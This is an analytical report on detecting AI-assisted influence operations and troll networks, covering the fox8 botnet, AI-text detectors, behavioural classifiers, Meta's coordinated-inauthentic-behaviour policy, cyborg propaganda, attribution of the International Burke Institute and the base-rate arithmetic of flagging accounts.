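The highlighted words are probably the most useful part for an analyst. X-Troll highlighted "leaders of the gangs" and "provocations" in a post it correctly attributed to a troll, and "human civilization" in a passage about geopolitics by a genuine user it wrongly flagged. An analyst could use those words to reject the second result within seconds. The error also shows a limit of the approach. Politicians and activists also use loaded language and claim that everybody agrees with them, so finding these techniques doesn't show that anyone is lying about who they are.

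The records were uneven, as in Twitter's archive with its added controls. The 31 Internet Research Agency accounts had about 2,200 posts each, while their comparison accounts had about 345 each.

### How fox8 was found

The fox8 network became known because its operator carelessly let the bots post whatever ChatGPT returned. Their posts included the stock refusals that ChatGPT gives to some forbidden requests, which describe it as an AI language model.

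Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. The rest were probably bots.

Some of these bots kept linking to the same three websites, which were made to look like news outlets. The same owner had registered all three within two days in February 2023. The sites shared an IP address, took their articles from established media and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that had linked to any of them.

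The bots were hard to identify individually. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, and they posted stolen selfies and a fairly even mix of original tweets, replies and retweets. Their connections made them easier to identify as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas follower numbers among real users vary enormously. Two accounts in the network were also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts outside it that had posted the same phrase.

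The bots had accidentally posted 1,205 of these self-revealing messages. In 81% of them ChatGPT refused to write something harmful or hateful, and in 12% it explained that it couldn't do what the operator had asked, such as browse Twitter. Harmless requests don't produce refusals and leave no such trace, so the 81% doesn't mean the operator mostly wanted abuse.

### How detectors did on fox8

Yang and Menczer ran three existing tools on the accounts, including OpenAI's classifier and GPTZero, a commercial detector. OpenAI's classifier scored text from 0 to 100, and OpenAI treated scores above 90 as possibly written by AI.

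| Tool | What it received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Botometer | The whole account | Almost no bots above the cut-off |
| OpenAI's classifier | All of an account's tweets joined together | Most scores near zero, meaning human |
| OpenAI's classifier | One tweet at a time | High for the refusals, anywhere on the scale for other tweets |
| GPTZero | Joined tweets, and single sentences | Near zero, even for the refusals |

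Botometer's failure is understandable, since its developers trained it before ChatGPT existed and it doesn't look for AI-written text. OpenAI's classifier was the only tool that showed some promise, so the researchers built a test on it. They scored each tweet and averaged the scores for each account. The bots averaged 57.7 and the human accounts 48.6. A cut-off of 52.7 gave an F1 of 0.84.

They then tried the test on 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts. It flagged 815 (41%), though the researchers believed AI-run bots were still rare at the time. They checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60, higher than the average for fox8 bots.

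Tests for coordination did far better. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that comparing retweets and comparing posting times each gave an F1 of 0.99 on the same 1,140 bots and an equal number of human accounts. These scores are partly due to the dataset, because the human accounts' tweets were collected years before ChatGPT, so the bots could hardly have shared retweets or posting times with them. But Yang and Menczer also found strong links among the bots when comparing them with accounts from the same months, so the bots were still much easier to detect as a group than one at a time.

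### Why one short post is hard to judge

An AI-text detector relies on small differences in wording. Suppose a language model is, on average, 5% more likely than a person to choose each word in a post. The odds that a model wrote the post rise by a factor of 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6, after ten words and by a factor of more than 17,000 after 200 words. Words in a real text depend on one another, so the real increase is smaller, but long texts still provide much more evidence than short ones.

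If one post in 20 on a platform is AI-written, a ten-word post with these clues has only about an 8% chance of being AI-written. As models improve and their wording gets closer to a person's, detectors need more text. Joining an account's posts together supplies more text, but the result doesn't read like anything a person or a model would write in one go. Yang and Menczer suspected that this had misled OpenAI's classifier.

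Detectors of AI-written text have improved since 2023. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that detectors rarely flag human writing but sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors. This is a serious weakness for finding propaganda accounts, because an AI-written persona imitates a particular kind of person. Cinus and colleagues used a detector designed for posts on X, which had a precision between 0.87 and 0.97 on its validation data. They accepted lower recall to avoid flagging genuine users.

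Ordinary people also use language models, so correctly identifying a post as AI-written is only weak evidence that its account belongs to a propaganda operation. The evidence is stronger when AI-written posts are concentrated in one place.

### Adding up weak results

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, looks for such concentrations by running a detector on each message and then combining the results by user, period and topic.

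A detector that is unreliable on single posts can still reveal AI writing in a large group of posts. Suppose it flags 5% of posts by people and 60% of posts by AI. One flagged post is weak evidence that AI wrote it. But if 200 posts on a new topic appear within an hour and the detector flags 45, something is unusual. It would flag about ten if people had written them all, and chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large. From the two rates, an analyst can also estimate that AI wrote about a third of the posts, without knowing which ones.

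Grimme used a GPT model to write artificial messages and mixed them into streams of real posts, so he knew which ones were artificial. The strongest detector he compared was based on RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often retrain as a classifier. When he added synthetic campaigns to the data, they were clearly visible in the combined results. He then applied the same method to real posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Both AI-written text and signs of coordination increased, whether he grouped the messages by user, by period or by new topic.

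Grimme knew the right answer in the experiment but not in the election data, so the two support different conclusions. A rise in AI-written posts during 2024 could come from campaigns, from voters who had started using ChatGPT, or from both. Pooling also removes only random errors. If a detector tends to mistake very short posts for AI-written ones, and a topic attracts many people writing "amen", the errors will not cancel out and the pooled result will look like a campaign. An analyst should compare a suspicious topic with another that attracts similar people and posts of similar length.

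### Personas that are too consistent

Language models can easily stay in character, and *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) suggests that analysts could use this consistency to detect them. Olejnik wrote eight short persona descriptions, each with an ideology, a communication style, a tone and an attitude to the other person. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. He gave them to four small language models and had each persona answer 180 posts from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView.

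Each persona answered every post twice, once directly and once by replying to the comment that had changed the original poster's mind. This produced 11,520 replies. One of the four models then scored how well each reply matched the persona's style, tone and political stance. Olejnik ran the experiment on consumer hardware and used no human raters.

The persona description explained more of the differences between replies than the choice of model did. An operator who switched models would therefore still produce much the same character, which helps anyone tracking it. The personas also held to their ideology more strongly, and produced more extreme content, when they had to answer a counterargument. Olejnik concludes that defenders should look for excessive stability across subjects and conversations.

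This is still an idea for a detector, because Olejnik's experiment had no human writers and so didn't test whether the consistency separates AI accounts from people. Plenty of genuine partisans also sound the same whatever the subject and hold their position more firmly when somebody disagrees with them. The model that scored the replies had written a quarter of them, so it may have scored its own too generously. Olejnik also cites research by Kovač and colleagues, who found that the values most models express are less stable than people's. Both results may hold, since a short description that a model rereads before every reply is easier to follow than a whole set of values. But if Kovač's result applies to longer conversations, an analyst should look for inconsistency instead.

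### Turning activity into a sequence

Tests of behaviour over time use the type and order of an account's actions, not what its posts say. Ariyarathne and colleagues write T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a pause, so an account that replies, waits, posts, waits and reposts becomes p.T.r. A second string records the kinds of content in each post, such as text, a link, a hashtag or an image.

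They then cut the string into segments, for instance wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour, and measure how much it changes from one segment to the next. One measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the action counts. If an account posts twice, reposts once and replies once in the first segment, then posts twice and reposts twice in the second, the distance between the segments is 0.13. If it only reposted in the first and only replied in the second, the distance would be 1.

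The other measure depends on file compression:

NCD(a, b) = (C(ab) − min(C(a), C(b))) / max(C(a), C(b))

C is the compressed size of a string, and ab is segments a and b joined together. If b repeats a, ab compresses to hardly more than a alone, so the distance is close to 0. This measure reflects the order of actions, which the cosine measure mostly loses.

The distances for one account form two distributions, one for its actions and one for its content. Dividing each into ten ranges gives 20 numbers that describe the account. A simple classifier compares these numbers with those of labelled accounts and assigns the most common label among the closest matches.

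Genuine users changed moderately, mostly by 0.1 to 0.3. Some bots hardly changed, which suggests a script, while others changed drastically, perhaps because an operator had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same influence operation changed in similar ways, but the pattern differed between operations.

Using the 20 numbers, the method detected bots fairly well, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.92 for Botometer, which uses far more features. On fox8 it scored 0.94, below the tests for shared retweets and posting times. It did best relative to the other tests on Twitter's archive of state-linked accounts, where it averaged 0.88 across 32 campaigns, compared with 0.76 for posting times, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.53 for shared retweets.

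It had the highest score on 24 of the 32 campaigns. Some of the weaker results are below.

| Campaign | Behaviour change | Best coordination test |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 0.71 | 0.81 (posting times) |
| Iran, fifth dataset | 0.74 | 0.79 (posting times) |
| Egypt and UAE | 0.74 | 0.76 (posting times) |
| Russia, first dataset | 0.74 | 0.71 (shared retweets) |
| Spain | 0.81 | 0.98 (shared retweets) |
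| Uganda, second dataset | 0.87 | 0.99 (shared retweets) |

The accounts in the Spanish and Ugandan operations evidently reposted so much of the same material that comparing their retweets was enough to detect them. The Qatari result is unreliable because the operation had very few accounts, so a few mistakes change the score a lot.

The average of 0.88 should be discounted more heavily, because the researchers tested each account with a classifier trained on all the other accounts in the same campaign and reported the best of ten settings. The coordination tests used no labelled accounts, and an analyst facing a new campaign would have none either. The finding that every operation has its own pattern of change suggests that a classifier trained on one might not recognise another.

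### Inferring a habit

Schneider and colleagues look at what an account tends to do in a given situation, which they call its policy. Suppose other users have replied to an account 40 times, and it answered 26 times, waited 12 times and started a new thread twice. Its policy in that situation is 65% reply, 30% wait and 5% new thread. A table of these percentages for every situation describes the account's habits, whatever it writes about.

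Counting is the simplest way to get the table, but it leaves gaps for accounts with few actions. The researchers also tried two methods that fill them. One trains a program to imitate the account until a second program can't distinguish the two. The other works out which outcomes the account's behavior seems aimed at, such as getting replies, and derives its likely actions from those.

The trolls came from Reddit's list of Internet Research Agency accounts. Only 147 of the 944 had any activity that the researchers could retrieve, and 99 had enough to analyse. The other users brought the total to 12,064, with more than 38 million recorded steps between 2015 and 2018. Classifiers then had to pick out the trolls, either from their policies or from the text of their posts. These are the macro-F1 scores for the best policy method and for the text:

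| Actions available | Policy | Text |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| First 50 | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| All | 94.9% | 91.2% |

Macro-F1 overstates how well both methods detect trolls. It averages the F1 scores for trolls and ordinary users, and because trolls are so rare here, a classifier gets almost all the ordinary users right and scores close to 100% on them. The F1 for trolls alone is therefore probably about 90% with all the data. With three actions, it would be around 83% for the policies and about 50% for the text.

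Three actions were enough because the trolls tended to begin by starting several threads in quick succession. Newcomers to Reddit usually start by replying to somebody, since a new thread draws attention to them before they know the forum's customs. Fifty of the 99 trolls spent most of their activity starting threads, and 31 mostly commented directly on other people's threads. The remaining 18 behaved more like ordinary users but started threads about seven times as often. Hardly any trolls had long exchanges.

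The classifier kept missing three accounts that mostly replied to others, including one that devoted 77.5% of its actions to replies. Schneider and colleagues read the accounts' posts and found no clear sign of state influence, so Reddit may have flagged them by mistake or relied on data that outsiders can't see, such as IP addresses. The three may also have been the personal accounts of people who worked for the Agency.

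The researchers also tested the policies on corrupted data. When they replaced 40% of the actions with random ones, the counting method still scored 90.9%. They then simulated hijacked accounts, where a troll's behaviour follows a genuine user's history. Policies beat text by two percentage points when the genuine part made up a tenth of the record. When it made up half, the two scored the same, and the text results varied less. A classifier that scores an account's whole history can therefore miss a change of owner. Comparing early and late periods, as Ariyarathne and colleagues do, is better suited to detecting such a change.

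### Choosing between the tests

| | Content | AI authorship | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Posts, plus recent examples from the same campaign | Plenty of text per account or topic | A few dozen ordered actions, plus labelled accounts |
| Main cost | Frequent retraining and expert labelling | Checking false alarms by hand | Collecting labelled accounts for each platform |
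| Unseen campaigns | Poor without examples | Possible, but results don't identify an operation | Largely untested |
| Effect of rewording | Can be large, though links may survive | Paraphrasing lowers accuracy | None on the actions themselves |

At X's listed rate, 300 posts cost $1.50 per account, whether an analyst tests what the account writes or how it behaves. The tests differ in the labels they need. Tian and colleagues had experts annotate 586 posts for X-Troll's module on judgments and personas alone, and Alizadeh's method needs fresh examples every month. The behavioural methods reduce each account to a short list of numbers, which an ordinary laptop can process, but somebody still has to supply accounts known to belong to an operation.

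The best evidence on following a campaign as it develops comes from content tests, because Alizadeh and colleagues tested new months, new accounts and another platform. But they and the behavioural researchers mostly measured something easier than finding a new operation. Schneider and colleagues studied one operation on one platform. They cite an earlier study that inferred the habits of the same agency's accounts on Twitter and reached an AUC of 0.89. This suggests the approach works on two platforms, but both studies covered the same operator.

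The strongest argument for the behavioural tests is that rewording posts should not affect them. A language model can rewrite every post an account makes without changing its sequence of posts, replies and pauses. But this advantage is inferred from how the method works, because nobody in these studies rewrote the text to measure how much accuracy the content classifier would lose.

Language models may also change how accounts behave. The Internet Research Agency's staff probably avoided long conversations on Reddit because these take time and good English. Language models remove both obstacles, and the Israeli network with the "Mother-Child" accounts used one to write comments that fitted each post. A classifier trained on Reddit data, in which trolls started threads and seldom replied, might mistake such accounts for ordinary users.

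Schneider and colleagues recommend combining short records of behaviour with the text and sending doubtful cases to an analyst instead of suspending accounts automatically. An analyst with a list of exposed accounts could train one classifier on text and another on behaviour, using the list and genuine users who discuss the same subject, then read the accounts on which the two disagree. If an account's text looks ordinary but its habits match the operation's, it may be using a better writer or a language model. An account with suspicious text and ordinary habits is more likely to belong to a person who shares the campaign's opinions.

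## Telling an organised operation from a genuine campaign

Coordination tests link the accounts of genuine activists as readily as those of troll farms, because people who agree also act together. Animal rights groups, for example, send members instructions through a mailing list, and the members flood a chosen page with the same message.

*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) notes that activists are usually coordinated but genuine, and that a lone fake account is deceptive without being coordinated. At the time, nobody had reported a way to tell genuine from deceptive coordination automatically. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) still described results on this problem as limited.

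### Nineteen networks on Facebook

Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, show that the pattern of coordination reveals little about whether a campaign is genuine. They started with accounts that had shared stories Facebook's fact-checkers had rated as false or misleading, then looked for others that repeatedly shared the same links within 60 seconds of them. They kept only the most extreme cases, accounts with at least 23 such links in common, which left 743 Pages and groups in 19 networks.

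One network, made up of anonymous Czech Pages, was an influence operation. The others included media groups sharing news stories, advertisers promoting gambling and scams, and people sharing memes for or against a politician. In both the Czech network and the media groups, every account shared everything, so Rogers and Righetti could tell them apart only by looking at who ran the accounts.

Even then, they found that openness varied. Supporters of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then Mexico's president, used their own identities and did not hide their politics. The Daily Wire, an American conservative media company, was behind Pages that had grassroots-sounding names and all shared its posts without disclosing the connection, and the Czech Pages disclosed nothing.

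The sample can't show how common influence operations are among coordinated accounts, because it began with accounts that had shared dubious stories and kept only the most tightly coordinated ones.

### Meta's definition and what it leaves out

Facebook, now Meta, introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in July 2018, when it announced further action against the Internet Research Agency, according to *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024). Gleicher (2018), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained it in a video that December. The wording has changed several times since.

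| Version | What counts |
|---|---|
| 2018 | People or Pages cooperate to mislead others about their identity or activities |
| 2019 | Accounts, Pages or groups cooperate to mislead people or Facebook, and fake accounts are central |
| 2022 | "Adversarial threat actors" use fake accounts in sophisticated ways to influence public debate |
| Current | Sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and operators try to evade detection or appear authentic |

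Meta judges manipulation campaigns by their behaviour rather than their content. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) explains that most of what these campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable if it came from genuine users.

Rogers and Righetti argue that the definition has narrowed from people and organisations in general to hostile ones, and that this lets Meta leave a lot of coordinated promotion alone. They think the Daily Wire's Pages would no longer qualify for removal. Enforcement probably matters too, because a journalist had reported a similar network of Daily Wire Pages in 2019 and Rogers and Righetti still found one in 2024.

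Their analysis stops at the 2022 version. Meta has since rewritten the policy, apparently in late 2025, when its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced changes to "simplify and refine" it. The change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy shows that Meta dropped the condition that an operation must mainly seek to manipulate public debate, which widens the definition. But Meta also deleted the lines that forbade using inauthentic accounts or Pages to deceive users about how popular something is or who controls a Page. The line about control best fitted the Daily Wire's Pages. Meta may still act against fake popularity under other rules, such as those on spam.

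Real people acting under their own names mostly fall outside the definition. A separate 2021 policy covers networks of mainly genuine users, but only if they organise to break other rules and cause harm. It does not affect political posts that break no rule.

One reason Facebook drew the line at fake accounts was that it had seen real people unwittingly post memes made by influence operators, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. The same article quotes Shannon McGregor, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, who called enlisting supporters in coordinated posting "a routine campaign practice". The hard case she was writing about involved Turning Point Action, a conservative American group. *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?* (McGregor, 2020) describes how Twitter and Facebook removed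 accounts associated with the group after The Washington Post revealed that it was directing their comments on news posts. Many of the comments cast doubt on the electoral process.

Discussing the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in Slate, the legal scholar evelyn douek wrote, "Coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree," as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020). *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* objects that the term confuses a false identity with an intent to manipulate. A dissident may post under a false name only to stay out of prison, and a paid influencer may mislead followers under a real one.

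### Cyborg propaganda

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes cyborg propaganda, which falls between an organised operation and a genuine campaign. An organiser has AI write messages for real, verified people to post. Unlike the people behind cyborg accounts, the participants don't need to automate anything.

Suppose an organisation wants to stop a new tram line. Its campaign app sends every member the same instruction, perhaps prompted by software that tracks what people are saying about the project. A language model then writes a different post for each member, using their background and earlier posts to imitate their style. A retired teacher gets a measured paragraph about the budget, and a student gets a joke about roadworks. Each member approves the text and posts it. The app tracks which posts do well, and the organisation uses the results to adjust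 the next instruction and the model's writing.

The teacher would pass most tests for single accounts, because she is a real person with a real history and she pressed the button herself. A search for duplicate text would also fail. The posts might still cluster in time, but so would posts by people reacting to the same news about the trams.

#### Act.IL and LogiVote

Kunst and colleagues cite Act.IL, a pro-Israel app, as one of the first publicly documented platforms for organising ordinary people to amplify political messages. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab analysed it in 2019, and it was active until 2022, before language models were widely available. It is therefore an example of real volunteers under central direction more than of AI writing.

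LogiVote comes closer to the full description. It generates a unique comment for each user to post from their own account, and its makers market it to campaign professionals across the political spectrum. In 2026, Rory White of Canada's National Observer confirmed that it had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. White also co-wrote the paper, so the paper does not independently confirm the reporting.

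Kunst and colleagues assembled the complete loop from several products, relying partly on promotional material, which they treat as evidence of what the makers say their tools can do. They also cite the leaked GoLaxy documents, but those describe fake accounts, not real participants. The evidence supports the claim that companies are selling the parts, but it doesn't show how many people post this way or whether they persuade anyone.

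#### Deception or organisation?

On the critical reading, such a campaign misleads the public about where opinion comes from. Readers believe that hundreds of neighbours have each reached the same view, when one organiser has reached it and the neighbours have agreed to pass it on. The participants also lose something, because they approve words instead of finding their own. Kunst and colleagues think the concealed source may be the more serious problem, because many people now use AI to draft things.

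On a sympathetic reading, the app works like a trade union. Platforms already favour paid advertising and influencers, so a few dozen residents posting separately will go unheard. AI can help people who struggle to put their opinions into writing, and users who edit the draft are at least its co-authors. In an authoritarian state, an app that released thousands of critical posts at once could protect people who would be in danger if they spoke up alone.

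Kunst and colleagues name four conditions that would all have to hold for the sympathetic reading to be credible:

- Poor groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones.
- Participants can see who issued the instruction, who paid for it and why.
- Participants can change the text substantially.
- The operator is identifiable and discloses as much as other political spenders do.

They conclude that the commercial tools meet none of the four conditions. That goes further than their evidence, especially on editing, since they have no data on how often users rewrite the drafts. The conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a particular campaign. A residents' group that names its organiser and publishes its instructions would meet most of them even if AI wrote every post.

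#### The proposed remedies

Existing rules mostly miss this practice. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires organisations to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it, and here a person always approves the post. Kunst and colleagues make three main proposals:

- **Registration.** A platform would have to register as a political action committee (an American body that raises and spends money on elections), or the local equivalent, if it writes or selects the content, directs the timing and targeting, and takes money from a political actor for doing so. It would then have to disclose its funding.
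- **Data access.** Regulators would spell out that researchers' rights under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act include posting times, connections between accounts and clusters of similar content.
- **Amplification.** International standards would require platforms to assess and limit the spread of AI-written coordinated content, with fines for those that promote whatever gets the most engagement.

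They also suggest limiting how quickly users can approve AI-written posts, and letting users label coordinated campaigns. They acknowledge that the limit could burden people who write in a second language, and that organisers could have their own participants swamp the labels.

Registration looks the most promising because it would tell the public who is behind a paid campaign without restricting what any participant says. But it might not cover a government or party that built its own app, which would receive no payment for running it and so might not meet the third condition. In the United States, Kunst and colleagues expect state election law to move faster than the deadlocked federal commission. The amplification standard is the hardest to write because it would have to define coordination without including posts that are popular for ordinary reasons.

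### Evidence that posts can't supply

An analyst who wants to know who is behind a campaign eventually has to look beyond what the accounts post.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure, such as web hosts, IP addresses and analytics tags | Iranian websites (below) | Unrelated customers may use the same host |
| Payments | Ads for the International Burke Institute (below) | Operators can pay through intermediaries |
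| Account purchases | The 10,000 accounts that IntelEye bought | One seller may supply many clients |
| Leaked files | Emails from a propaganda office in Jiangxi | Files may be incomplete, or may exaggerate for a customer or a boss |
| Court records | The list of South Korean intelligence officers' accounts | An indictment contains allegations, which a court may never test |
| AI companies' logs | Russian prompts about the Burke Institute (below) | Each company sees only the use of its own models |

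Outsiders can sometimes collect evidence about infrastructure. In Germany, researchers examined coordinated Facebook groups of fans of the far-right party AfD and found that the same few people administered many of them. Rogers and Righetti recall that one large group, whose name expressed distrust of parliament, had an AfD politician among its administrators.

The Iranian websites belonged to a long-running operation called Endless Mayfly. In December 2025, Meta attributed it to the International Union of Virtual Media, a propaganda group under US sanctions for its ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For years the sites had used one small Iranian hosting provider and a limited range of IP addresses. In early 2024 many of them moved to new addresses, apparently to hide the connection, but they moved at the same time, which revealed it.

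The operators had also reused analytics tags (snippets of code that count visitors), plugins and page footers. Many websites share one of these, but public searches showed that the combination was extremely rare. The searches led to an Iranian web designer who had run a core part of the network that Facebook removed in 2018. The same reasoning applies to rare links in a coordination network.

### The International Burke Institute

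The International Burke Institute is a fake think tank whose invented analysts appeared in Instagram videos. It described itself as an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Its website listed famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) explains how investigators uncovered the operation behind this front, starting from AI-generated social media posts. The people who requested the posts wrote their prompts in Russian, reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and told it to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. One of them repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of posts from a set of Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye.

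The investigators then found that 34 of 36 articles linked to the website's experts were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong names. An article on migration by researchers at the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another text mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", which makes sense only as a bad translation of "traffic-light coalition" from Russian or a related language.

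OpenAI shared information with Meta, whose own investigation found links to people in Russia. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. The network had spent about $6,400 on ads, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Paying in quetzales is odd for an Israeli institute addressing mainly French readers, but it doesn't show who ran the network.

In a statement reported by The Jerusalem Post, the institute denied any link to foreign information operations and said that it published original research and kept a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". The misattributed articles contradict the second claim. So does *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, in which Brandt found that the site listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, where she works, none of whom had heard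 of the site.

The copied articles show that the institute lied about its work, but an ordinary fraudster might have done the same. The evidence linking it to Russia comes mainly from the logs, with some support from the translation error. Meta's finding strengthens that evidence because Meta can see its own account and payment records, but it is not wholly independent, since the investigation began with OpenAI's tip. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. Their role is unresolved, and OpenAI says it can't determine how they relate to the operators in Russia.

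The logs existed only because the operators used ChatGPT for promotional posts, since OpenAI's models had not written the website's articles.

### Attributing an operation to people, firms and states

Claims about who is responsible come in degrees, and each degree needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts form a deceptive network | Coordinated behaviour, plus evidence of false identities | The anonymous Czech Pages |
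| People in a certain country run it | Account records, language, payments or infrastructure that point there | The Burke Institute |
| A particular firm runs it | Contracts, staff or systems that lead to the firm | Russia's Social Design Agency |
| A state directs it | Evidence of orders, control or funding | The Russian bot farm, whose users an FSB officer led, according to the US Justice Department |

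Meta words its attributions carefully in its August report, but readers often interpret them less carefully. Meta reports that the network aimed at Hungary had "links to individuals in Russia", but does not claim that the Russian government was involved. For the Israeli "Mother-Child" network, it names neither the seller nor the clients. It calls Dialog "state-linked" because Moscow's city government founded it, but that does not show who ordered the campaign in Armenia.

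Finding the person who posts may not bring an analyst much closer to the sponsor. In 2025, Meta removed a network aimed at sub-Saharan Africa, made up of 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages with about 621,400 followers in total. Local freelancers who managed social media for a living ran the network, and Meta has no evidence that most of them knew they were probably working for Russians. They worked separately but ran nearly identical ads, often within two days of one another, with the same odd spellings, such as "fr@nce". Meta took this as a sign that somebody was giving them instructions elsewhere.

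Many of the freelancers used their own accounts, so this operation was a borderline case under Meta's definition. Meta removed it because they had tried to evade its checks on political ads and had used fake accounts to return after earlier removals.

When no records are available, some researchers try to infer the sponsor from features of the campaign. *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* proposes sorting campaigns by scale, sophistication and degree of disguise, on the theory that a sponsor with more at stake will pay for better disguise. This could help an analyst decide where to look, but firms now sell elaborate campaigns to anyone who can pay. A campaign's content is a worse guide to its sponsor. The Russian network aimed at Hungary posed partly as Ukrainian media, and the French agency LKM wrote stories with opposite slants for different audiences.

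### The Yandex claim

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company best known for its search engine. Posts on X claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of the AfD, Donald Trump and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views. John Kelly, the founder of the network analysis firm Graphika, tested the claims in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, published on 13 October.

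The most cited chart came from Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic. Automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak on 11 October. Most of that traffic is Yandex's own crawler, the program that reads web pages for its search engine, so it fell when the data centres stopped. The chart did not cover social media accounts, but one post with 674,000 views put Reform UK's logo beside it and said the party's traffic had collapsed.

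Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a different chart, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%. The chart gave no platform or source. He added that the drop would be telling if confirmed, but the newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day under a headline about a collapse.

Graphika compared the AfD-related accounts it tracks on Sunday 11 October with the same accounts a week earlier.

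| | 4 October | 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 |
| Active accounts | 1,037 | 1,022 |

Posts fell by 4%, which is within normal variation, since the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks. None of the Western communities named in the claims had lost their active accounts or their heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities, where an outage at a Russian company would be expected to reduce activity.

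Graphika's figures show that the accounts as a whole had not gone quiet. The people who spread the claim had assumed they had, and also that Russian operators needed Yandex's servers and that only the strikes could explain the silence. The figures don't rule out Russian accounts in these communities, because an operation that used other servers would have kept posting, and a handful of accounts could have stopped without visibly changing the totals.

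## Deciding how far to trust a finding

Graphika could check the Yandex claim against accounts it already followed. More often, an analyst has a list of flagged accounts and must judge how many belong to genuine users. That number depends on both how accurate the tests are and how rare operation accounts are.

### When the target is rare

Suppose 100,000 accounts discussed an election and 1,000 of them belong to an operation. An analyst checks the links that accounts share, using a test with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The test flags 900 of the operation's accounts and 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine ones, so its precision is 900 / 5,850, or about 15%.

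The same test would have a precision of about 95% in a pool of 1,000 operation accounts and 1,000 genuine ones, because it would flag 900 of the operation accounts and 50 of the genuine ones. Researchers often use balanced pools like this, as Ariyarathne and colleagues did. These pools are a fair way to rank methods, but an analyst who tests a whole debate should expect much lower precision.

The analyst then runs a wording test on the 5,850 flagged accounts. The test has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, and its errors are independent of the link test's errors.

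| | Operation accounts | Genuine accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Flagged on links | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Flagged on links and wording | 720 | 99 | 88% |

Precision rises to 88%, while total recall falls to 72%, because 280 operation accounts have now slipped past one test or the other.

The arithmetic is quicker with odds. Before any test, the odds that an account belongs to the operation are 1 to 99. Each test multiplies the odds by its recall divided by its false positive rate, which is 18 for the link test and 40 for the wording test, giving final odds of 720 to 99. If the operation had only 100 accounts, the starting odds would be 1 to 999, and the same two tests would leave 72 operation accounts and about 100 genuine ones, a precision of 42%.

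Some analysts only want to know how many operation accounts there are. Counting the flagged accounts would give 5,850, almost six times too many. A simple correction is available:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct. If the analyst believes the false positive rate is 4%, the estimate rises to about 2.2%, and at 6% it falls below zero. When the target is this rare, a small error in the false positive rate can shift the estimate by more than the true share, and few analysts know that rate to within a percentage point for the debate they are studying.

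The starting odds also depend on where the accounts came from. Elmas found that 16.5% of the accounts people had looked up on Botometer scored at least 0.8, the usual threshold for a bot-like account. Among accounts that five or more people had looked up on the same day, 28.3% did. By August 2026, X had suspended 22.3% of this second group, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all the accounts people had checked. Suspicion from several people therefore raises the odds that an account is automated, though most of the accounts they suspected scored below 0.8.

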